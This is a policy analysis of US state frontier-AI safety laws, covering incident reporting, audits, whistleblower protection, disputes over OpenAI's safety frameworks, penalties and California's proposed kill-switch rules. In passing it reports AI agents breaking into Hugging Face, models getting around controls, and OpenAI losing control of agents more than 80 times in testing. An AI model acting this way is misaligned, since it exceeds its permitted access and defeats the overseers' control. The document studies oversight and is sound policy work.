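Engineers can identify each of these events without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. A failed attempt inside a working test environment would not count. The Hugging Face break-in would have qualified, as would the theft of a model by a foreign government.

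Large developers' internal-use summaries are already a suitable place to report lesser events. Legislators could require the summaries to include the number and type of failed escapes, so officials could see trends without reading a separate report on each attempt.

Too many reports could overwhelm the agency that receives them, but that is mostly a reason to define reportable incidents carefully. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they have well-staffed legal departments, so even a fairly broad rule would bring reports from a small group equipped to file them. SB 53 limits reporting so strictly that, in its first year, it didn't clearly require a report when AI models attacked several companies.

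### How many reports has Cal OES received?

SB 53 does not require Cal OES to publish a running count of incident reports, and journalists can't get individual reports through public-records requests. The law first requires figures in a yearly summary for the legislature and the governor, "beginning January 1, 2027". It isn't clear whether the first summary is due that day or at some point during the year.

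The summary will cover only critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so the year's best-known AI safety incident may not appear in it unless OpenAI or someone else filed a report anyway. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers missed what did happen, or that the events fell outside the definition.

Cal OES must also combine the information, remove names, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law covers so few companies that even a one-line description of an incident could reveal which developer was involved, so the office may decide it can publish little more than totals.

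New York's first summary is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. A developer may have to report the same incident to all three states. Because the summaries are anonymous, readers may not be able to tell whether entries in different states' summaries describe the same incident.

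## Who checks what developers say?

Developers write their own frameworks, run their own tests and decide whether an incident has happened. Outside auditors, developers' own employees and the staff of state offices can check what developers say. Only Illinois requires an audit, starting in 2028. California has passed two laws about auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Illinois and California protect some employees who report dangers, but New York's act has no such protection.

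### The Illinois audit

Under the Illinois act, a large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with section 10, which covers the framework, the transparency report, the internal-use summaries, misleading statements and redactions. This duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

Cooley describes the audit as a check on the whole act, but the text is narrower, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also gives the narrower reading. Incident reports, registration and whistleblowing are in other sections. The auditor must check whether a company follows the incident procedures in its framework, but not whether it met the state's 72-hour deadline.

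The state doesn't license or approve auditors, so the company picks its own. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has hired such experts as consultants could qualify. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the fee depend on the result. The act doesn't limit how long an auditor can keep the same client, and it doesn't stop the auditor's staff from later working for that client.

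Auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. This should cover test records and internal memos, but it's less clear whether it covers the model itself. An auditor who wanted to run a new test would have to argue that judging compliance required it.

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the company has "substantially complied" with section 10;
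- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out;
- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages conflicts;
- the method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to IEMA-OHS and the attorney general. The company makes the redactions, on the same grounds as for its other documents.

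State officials can request the report, but that clause also gives them only a redacted version. DLA Piper finds no explicit right to the full text. Yet the act exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the two offices from public-records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general might demand one in an investigation. The company must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

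A company that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. A critical report carries no penalty, but it could help the attorney general find where the company broke its framework, which does carry one. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. That risk gives companies some reason to take the audit seriously, but also a reason to choose a lenient auditor.

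### Passing the audit with an unsafe model

An auditor who checks whether a company kept its promises may learn little about whether its model is safe. Suppose a company promises in its framework to give each new model a 200-question exam on chemical weapons and to delay release if the model gets more than 80 percent right. A new model scores 74 percent. The company records the score, a senior manager approves the release, and the company summarizes the result in its transparency report. An auditor would find that the company had kept its promises.

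Now suppose an outside laboratory gives the same model to 50 untrained volunteers and asks them to do a harmless exercise that takes similar skills to making the weapon. Another 50 try the exercise with only a search engine. Thirty people in the first group succeed, and ten in the second. The model is a serious danger because it tripled the number of novices who could do the work. The written exam did not detect this, so the company would pass the Illinois audit even though its model failed a reasonable safety test.

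The opposite can happen too. A company that promised ten tests and ran nine might fail the audit even though its model was harmless.

A good auditor might still object to the standards used in the audit. The act requires auditors to have access to technical expertise, which they would hardly need just to confirm that someone held a meeting and signed a form. Section 10 also describes thresholds as a way to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, so an auditor could argue that a threshold fails that purpose if no dangerous model would reach it. Cooley expects audits to examine companies' judgments about catastrophic risk and whether their safeguards work. The act allows this, but the auditor's report only has to address compliance and internal controls, and the company can ignore its recommendations.

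Even so, the audit is useful. In California and New York, outsiders have no regular way to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised or reported the results accurately. An Illinois auditor can compare the published summary with the original records. But the audit also gives developers one more reason to keep their frameworks vague.

### California's two laws on auditors

California twice came close to requiring audits, in SB 1047 and in an earlier draft of SB 53. The two bills Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, regulate auditors instead.

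SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing how to measure them. An IVO's assessment is closer to the laboratory test in the example than to the Illinois audit. The designation covers AI systems of any size, so an IVO could assess a hiring tool as well as a frontier model.

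The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the application rules, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending an IVO. An applicant must disclose the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO can charge those companies market rates, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

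SB 813, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office credits the law with "establishing independent, third-party evaluations". It also calls the framework voluntary, so evaluations will happen only if companies choose to buy them.

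The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that earlier versions went further. Under the 2025 version, private bodies would have certified models, and courts would have presumed that a certified model's developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. By July 2026, the bill instead created a state commission to write safety standards. McNerney dropped the commission and the standards on August 24, two weeks before Newsom signed the bill. The state will therefore decide who is qualified to assess a model, but not how safe the model should be.

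Companies still have one incentive to get an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider whether the company had an audit under a standard identified through the law, though the audit doesn't settle the case. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, complained that companies would feel pressure to buy audits defensively, and asked legislators to say that the lack of an audit can't by itself prove negligence. The final text protects a company from liability based solely on failing to meet a standard, but doesn't mention companies that have no audit.

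AB 1405 is stricter, though its requirements fall on auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be registered with the Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). These are audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only tests whether a model can help make a weapon would apparently not have to register.

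A registered auditor must:

- turn down clients if a financial, business or employment tie would impair its independence;
- refuse to audit systems or controls that it helped design or run;
- keep people off an audit if they worked on its subject for the client in the past 12 months;
- tell the client what the audit did not cover, including any gaps in access;
- keep the supporting records for ten years.

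The law also forbids auditors' staff from negotiating for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), would have made them wait 12 months after the audit before working for the client. Under the final law, they could start as soon as the audit ends, as long as they hadn't negotiated for the job during it.

Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the state's accountancy board. The agency can remove other auditors from the registry after giving them notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem.

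| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Yes, yearly, if it is a large frontier developer | No | No |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with section 10 | Risks of an AI system | Controls needed to comply with state law |
| Who vets the auditor | The developer, within the act's limits | Government Operations Agency | Same agency registers auditors but does not endorse them |
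| Key date | Audits from January 1, 2028 | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Registration required from January 1, 2029 |

California will vet people to carry out a broader check than the one Illinois requires, but no company has to buy it. The dates are also poorly coordinated, because Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on the same day that California's criteria are due. A policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step toward audit requirements. That seems right, since a registry of auditors has limited use until some law requires an audit.

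### Which employees can report a danger

Employees may see a problem the day it occurs, while audits happen once a year. California and Illinois protect a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the frontier AI law.

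In Illinois, the employee can go to IEMA-OHS, the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The developer can't retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. It must also tell covered employees about their rights.

A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The person who made the report gets monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors receive the reports at least quarterly, except any accused of wrongdoing. Anonymity may be limited in practice, because if only six people worked on a test, a detailed complaint about it would leave few possible authors.

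Davis Wright Tremaine lists enhanced internal reporting among the Illinois act's distinctive features, but DLA Piper says that Illinois took its whistleblower protections from California. The Illinois act doesn't list retaliation among the violations that lead to a fine, and it gives nobody a new right to sue. An employee fired in retaliation would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act, which remains in force. California's protection is stronger because an employee can sue under SB 53 itself. In the text the Illinois Senate passed, the clause keeping employees' reports out of public records cites the wrong section.

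DLA Piper notes that New York's RAISE Act includes none of these protections. A worker there would have to rely on the state's general labor law.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrower than the Office of the Governor of California (2025) suggests when it says the law protects "whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. A specialist on a three-month contract to test a model for bioweapons risks doesn't qualify, even if they know more about the result than any employee. A salesperson who learns that the company hid a failed test doesn't qualify either.

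Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code may protect the salesperson. Industry groups opposing AB 1405 pointed out that it already protects employees who report wrongdoing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Hiding a failed test could break SB 53, so section 1102.5 would probably protect an employee who reported it to the state. It would help much less if the company had done something dangerous but legal.

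"Illusion" is therefore too strong for safety staff, who gained real protection, but fair for the contractors, who lost theirs before the bill passed.

### What state offices can check

State staff have less access than auditors and fewer technical specialists than the companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited the "limited resources and expertise of state government" as a reason to have qualified outside auditors.

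New York's DIGIT was only starting to hire in September 2026, though the state's attorney general has also created a unit to enforce the act. Less is publicly known about how many AI specialists work at Cal OES and IEMA-OHS. As emergency agencies, they know how to coordinate a response to a cyberattack or chemical release, but judging a developer's test of a model requires different skills. Cal OES's cybersecurity center may help more with hacking risks than with biological ones.

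Money should be the easier problem in New York and Illinois, where large developers share the cost of administration. If IEMA-OHS spent $3 million a year and ten developers split it equally, each would pay $300,000, or less than 0.1 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. California's SB 53 has no such fee. The state's AB 1405 lets the Government Operations Agency charge auditors enough to run the registry, although the legislature must approve the spending. An earlier version of SB 813 also allowed fees for IVO applicants, but the final version doesn't, so that work will compete for the agency's ordinary budget.

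Illinois officials must review developers' incident reports, but the act doesn't tell them to review the audits, so an understaffed office could file a critical audit without acting on it. Journalists and researchers may read the public versions of the audits more closely than the state does.

### Can outside auditors do the job?

Industry groups say there are hardly any qualified auditors. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2026 analysis, *SB 813*, they called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards, few rules for auditors' conduct and too little capacity for complex audits. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those standards come mostly from other fields. The Business Software Alliance adds that the California bill lets the state designate an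 independent verification organization (IVO) without requiring minimum experience or independent validation of its methods.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise. The Assembly committee concluded from the industry's letter that what was missing was a framework for choosing and supervising auditors, which California has now begun to build. Demand for auditors will also be small at first, since only a few companies are large frontier developers. Six AI companies have already promised the White House to hire outside auditors.

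The severity of the shortage depends on the kind of audit. Accounting firms already know how to check records, interview staff and test internal controls, and Cooley notes that the European Union requires independent audits of the largest online platforms. An accounting firm could probably handle the Illinois audit with a few technical consultants. Far fewer people can judge whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, and they often work for AI developers or recently did. The industry's objection is a good reason to phase in safety assessments, but a weak reason to delay compliance audits beyond 2028.

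The second worry is that auditors depend on the companies that pay them. Illinois bans fees tied to an audit's result, but a company can still replace a tough auditor with a friendlier one the next year, and the auditor knows this when writing the first report. Publishing auditors' names and conflicts of interest makes an obvious whitewash riskier for them, but it won't reveal a criticism they decided to soften.

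According to the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. Illinois could do something similar without a new tax, because it already collects fees from large developers. The state could add the cost of audits to those fees and assign an auditor to each company. Developers would still pay, but none could fire its own auditor, which would do more to make auditors independent than additional conflict-of-interest rules.

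Access also creates security risks. An auditor may see how a developer protects its model weights, or read test results that describe how the model helped with a weapon. A spy or thief who can't break into the developer's systems might try the auditor's instead. In Illinois, developers may require auditors to work on site and may forbid them to take notes, copy documents or remove anything. Those limits are sensible for the most dangerous material, but a developer could use them to make an audit slower and less thorough.

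Illinois's rules on audit records may conflict with California's. From 2029, a registered auditor in California must keep the records that support its findings for ten years, while a developer in Illinois can forbid its auditor to keep any records. An auditor who checks one framework against both states' laws would have to satisfy both rules, perhaps by sealing the records and storing them at the developer's office.

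Anthropic's proposal would bar evaluators from copying or disclosing confidential information but otherwise leave them mostly free to publish their concerns, including concerns about how the company treated them. Illinois has no equivalent guarantee. Its act requires auditors to describe the information they reviewed but doesn't expressly require them to report what the company refused to show them, which AB 1405 will require. Legislators could add that requirement without exposing confidential information.

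## Have developers complied so far?

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which is the easiest of SB 53's duties to check, but it is much harder to tell whether they follow it. A watchdog group has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, which OpenAI denies. By early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect, nobody appeared to have brought a court case under it.

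Outsiders can't judge compliance with two of the duties at all, because incident reports and internal-use summaries go to Cal OES in confidence.

### Who has published a framework

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected 43 versions of the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that METR had listed. The collection does not include OpenAI's newest document, which Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, dates to May. The table shows the companies most likely to be covered, plus three that may be.

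| Developer | Framework | Date | Company's account of what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 19, 2025; latest revision July 24, 2026 | Short changelog; earlier versions withdrawn |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | List of changes |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | April 7, 2026 | Changelog |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | New document |
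| xAI | Revised framework | December 30, 2025; revised June 30, 2026 | None found |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | Changelog with six items |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Only one version |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 | Only one version |

SB 53 required a framework from January 1, but OpenAI's is dated May. The company's existing public Preparedness Framework may have met the requirement until then. Amazon's and Nvidia's latest published documents predate the law, which matters only if they have trained a frontier model.

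Nobody appears to have surveyed all the transparency reports. OpenAI published system cards for each of the disputed releases, so the dispute is about what the cards left out.

### What studies of the documents found

No study appears to have scored these documents against SB 53 clause by clause. Zhu asked a narrower question, whether a reader of the company's explanation would learn which promises had changed. This bears on the duty to publish reasons for a material change.

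The study compares twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traces 710 commitments through them. For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether it had changed in a way that mattered, whether it had become stronger or weaker, and whether the company's account of the revision disclosed this. Companies had published an account for eight of the twelve pairs, which contained 392 material changes:

- In 118 cases (30 percent), the account didn't mention the change at all.
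- In another 134 (34 percent), it named the general subject but not what had happened to the promise.
- In the remaining 140 (36 percent), a reader could learn what had changed and in which direction.

Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies failed to fully disclose 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

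Companies showed no visible improvement in identifying material changes after SB 53 took effect. They failed to fully identify 60 percent of these changes before 2026 and 67 percent afterward. These figures come from three revisions before the law took effect and five after it, and Zhu says they can't support a conclusion about cause. One of the five was by Naver, a South Korean company that the law may not cover.

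Another weakness of the measurements is that Claude models did much of the coding and all of the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 items, they often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, though the overall rates moved by only a few percentage points. The finding that companies seldom list their changes one by one is more reliable than any exact percentage.

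Few of these omissions would violate SB 53, because the law requires developers to explain why they made changes, but not to list them. A company can write that it made its safeguards more flexible to keep up with the technology, without identifying the promises it loosened. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy showing all the edits would satisfy this proposal. Anthropic already publishes one for most revisions of its main safety policy, but did not for the largest revision, in February 2026, which made 86 material changes.

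xAI's revision of June 30, 2026, is a different matter. Zhu counted 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and found no explanation from the company. In the earlier version, for example, xAI said it would accept a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The new version replaced that number with general criteria. If this is the framework xAI relies on for SB 53, and it published no justification elsewhere, it seems to have missed a plain statutory duty. Zhu doesn't accuse it of breaking the law, and no public complaint seems to have focused on the point.

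The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, assesses the content of the frameworks in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing fuller frameworks but finds that these have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. A framework could lack all three and still comply with SB 53.

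*OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal compliance cases, misapplies SB 53 when it labels the documentation for Mistral AI's Mixtral model as a violation. Mistral released the model in 2023, two years before the law existed, and the "rule" in the example is one of the legislature's findings, which imposes no duty.

### The allegation about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The accusation concerns the releases of a GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in early September.

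OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set out risk tiers for cyber offense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control. Forlini reports that the company promised to assess each new model in all four categories and give it a tier from one to three in each. The tier determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply. But the system cards for the three releases have no sections matching the four categories and don't mention the tiers. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it."

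OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had tested the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. According to OpenAI, the newer document "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements."

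OpenAI must "comply with" its framework and summarize, in its transparency report, the risk assessments made under it. If it never assigned the tiers, it may not have complied with the framework. If it assigned them privately, it should have summarized the results for any category that counts as a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's best defense is that the Preparedness tests were the required assessments under another name. This is fairly convincing for hacking, since the public learned that OpenAI considered Astra extremely capable at it. If that defense holds, the missing tier number would be a small fault.

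The answer is much weaker for loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk, while SB 53 expressly lists a model evading its developer's control as a route to catastrophe. OpenAI reported in its safety overview for Astra that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face, so being safer than that model doesn't establish which tier Astra belongs in.

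Harmful manipulation, by contrast, isn't among SB 53's catastrophic risks, so OpenAI probably had no duty to summarize its assessment of that risk for California. The framework refers throughout to "systemic risk", the term in EU law, so OpenAI may have included the category for European regulators. It is unclear whether California can penalize a company for breaking a promise that SB 53 didn't require. The law's phrase "comply with" has no exception for optional promises, but a court might read one into it.

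Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have responded publicly to the allegation. The closest thing to a response is a general remark in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which concerns the Hugging Face investigation. The department said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws.

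### The earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The watchdog argued that, under the Preparedness Framework, this rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

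OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the model's safety report, it said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

This dispute is also about the meaning of "comply with", but here the disagreement is over what OpenAI had promised. A court would have to interpret a company's safety policy much as it would a contract. Under one common rule, courts interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. But SB 53 imposes penalties, and courts are often reluctant to penalize someone for breaking an unclear rule.

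OpenAI had no further duty if the clarification in its safety report only explained what the framework already meant. But if the clarification narrowed the promise, it was arguably a "material modification", and OpenAI should have published a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Otherwise any developer could wait until it released a model, then use the accompanying documents to decide what its safety policy meant.

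The evidence for the September allegation is stronger than for the February one, because anyone can check whether a system card contains a risk tier. To check the February allegation, an outsider would also have needed to know how autonomous the model was, and OpenAI held most of that evidence.

A nonprofit identified both cases by reading public documents. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had warned that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill he signed "does a little, not enough."

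### Who can enforce the laws, and what a violation costs

Only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalty under SB 53. The penalty applies when a large developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a false statement that the law prohibits, or violates its own framework.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who seeks the main penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
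| First violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Later violations | Up to $1 million each | Up to $3 million each | Up to $3 million each |
| Failing to register | No registration | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |

These sums are small for the companies concerned. A developer with exactly $500 million in annual revenue, just below the threshold for the main penalties, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The largest fine for one violation in any of the three states is $3 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in that much every four and a half minutes in 2024, when its revenue was about $350 billion.

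The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 doesn't specify. If California proved the September allegation and a court counted one violation for each release, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. If the court counted each missing category separately, there would be 12 violations and the maximum would be $12 million. Both amounts are small for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. It might be more concerned about the publicity and the internal records that a lawsuit would reveal.

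### The November lawsuits rely on older laws

Two groups of plaintiffs sued AI developers in San Francisco in November 2026, and neither built its case on SB 53.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. But some of the accusations closely resemble violations of SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

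He probably had two reasons to choose the older laws. They let him ask the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, while SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for penalties. They also don't depend on whether the Hugging Face break-in met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, and the state had already said that it didn't. SB 53 could still become part of the case, because California's unfair-competition law allows a court to treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

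The complaint also describes information that the state did not get through SB 53. Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 required OpenAI to report such an event only if it fitted one of the four narrow categories. Bonta says that even with subpoenas, the company supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. No court has ruled on Bonta's claims.

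In the other suit, filed four days earlier, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) gives their aim in its title. The title and opening of Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* name only that general law. SB 53 would have been a poor basis for the case because it doesn't let these groups seek its penalties, and it lets developers keep building dangerous models as long as they make the required disclosures.

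### What did the law itself change?

Companies were publishing safety frameworks well before California required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers expanded theirs in 2025, adding sections on risks such as harmful manipulation and misalignment. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice. So a framework or system card from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google is weak evidence that SB 53 works.

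The timing of some documents is better evidence of the law's influence. Anthropic issued its separate compliance framework 13 days before the law took effect, and xAI revised its framework two days before. But developers were also preparing for European rules that require similar documents, so these changes can't be attributed to California's law alone.

The law's clearest effect is that a misleading statement may now lead to civil liability, as the law firm ZwillGen advised developers. The Midas Project can now describe a broken safety promise as a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, and OpenAI has to answer the accusation as a legal matter.

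Regulation may also have lowered one standard. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, which it said was "to align with regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the European code set a yearly minimum. The change is minor, but it shows that a company can treat a legal minimum as the target.

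The Carnegie Endowment's November 10, 2026, assessment of SB 53 is favorable overall. Ziosi and coauthors call the law "a critical first step" that should not be the last. They want California to strengthen the system for evaluating models and to prepare for AI that automates its own research and development. They wrote the assessment to guide officials in carrying out the law, so their approval concerns its design and is little evidence of whether any company has obeyed it.

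Carnegie discloses that several contributors have since changed jobs, and says they finished their work on the report first. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead Newsom's working group, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen went to Cal OES, which receives the developers' reports, and Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins went to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The moves don't discredit the report, but Cuéllar is praising a "trust but verify" approach that he helped devise, and he now works for a company that the law covers.

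### What does compliance cost?

There appears to be no sound public estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. A good estimate would count only the extra work of writing the framework, preparing the filings and having lawyers check public statements, not the tests that companies would run anyway. Companies haven't published the cost of that extra work, and it would be hard to separate from the cost of complying with European rules.

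As a rough illustration, a developer that assigned ten people to the work full time, at $400,000 each including overhead, would spend $4 million a year. That is 0.8 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and about 0.001 percent for Alphabet. It is also four times California's maximum fine for a single violation, so a company that cared only about the fine might save money by breaking the law once and paying.

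## Are states moving from disclosure to required safety standards?

California has gone furthest toward required safety standards, but so far it has only proposals. On November 18, 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends that the state set safety standards for AI developers, require independent testing, and have the power to order a dangerous model shut down. Developers have no new duties until the legislature enacts the recommendations. Bills in Michigan, Massachusetts and Utah have not passed, and they would mostly have required disclosure.

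### Newsom's September order

Governor Newsom asked for the recommendations on September 18, two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes his change of mind to public alarm over the attacks by AI agents and over a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could kill everyone. Some of the ideas Newsom wanted studied came from SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier.

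In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom also cited apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and hacking by AI agents that in some instances went undetected for months. He gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to advise him, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts, on whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

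- placing independent verification organizations (IVOs), the state-designated auditors created by SB 813, inside large frontier developers' labs for periodic audits and evaluations;
- having outsiders verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking on an ongoing basis that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control events, such as the recent ones.

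The order gave instructions to state agencies and placed no requirements on developers. The governor's office promoted it as a step toward creating a kill switch, but the order did not yet require one, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

Its most immediate effect was on deadlines. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires, and begin work on AB 1405's registry of auditors by December 1, 2027. California should therefore have criteria for judging auditors before Illinois developers must start hiring them in 2028.

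Four outside experts advised on the report, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). They were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. Goldman described whether a model can be reliably shut down as one of the hardest questions in the field.

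### What the November report recommends

Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the main proposals. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters article, gives a fuller list. The right-hand column below contains only proposals.

| Subject | California law now | Proposed change |
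|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets baseline standards |
| Testing | The developer chooses its tests and need not hire outsiders | Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, mostly after someone has been hurt | Within 48 hours, for more kinds of incident |
| Ability to shut a model down | Not required | Developers of large systems must demonstrate it |
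| Shutdown orders | No such power in SB 53 | The state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| AI that designs its successors | Frameworks cover the risks of internal use in general | The state can cap it, and developers disclose the computing they use to automate AI development |
| Auditors | The state will designate IVOs, but developers need not hire one | The state licenses auditors, can revoke a license, and may assign them to developers |
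| Whistleblowers | Employees who work on safety risks | Contractors and former employees too |

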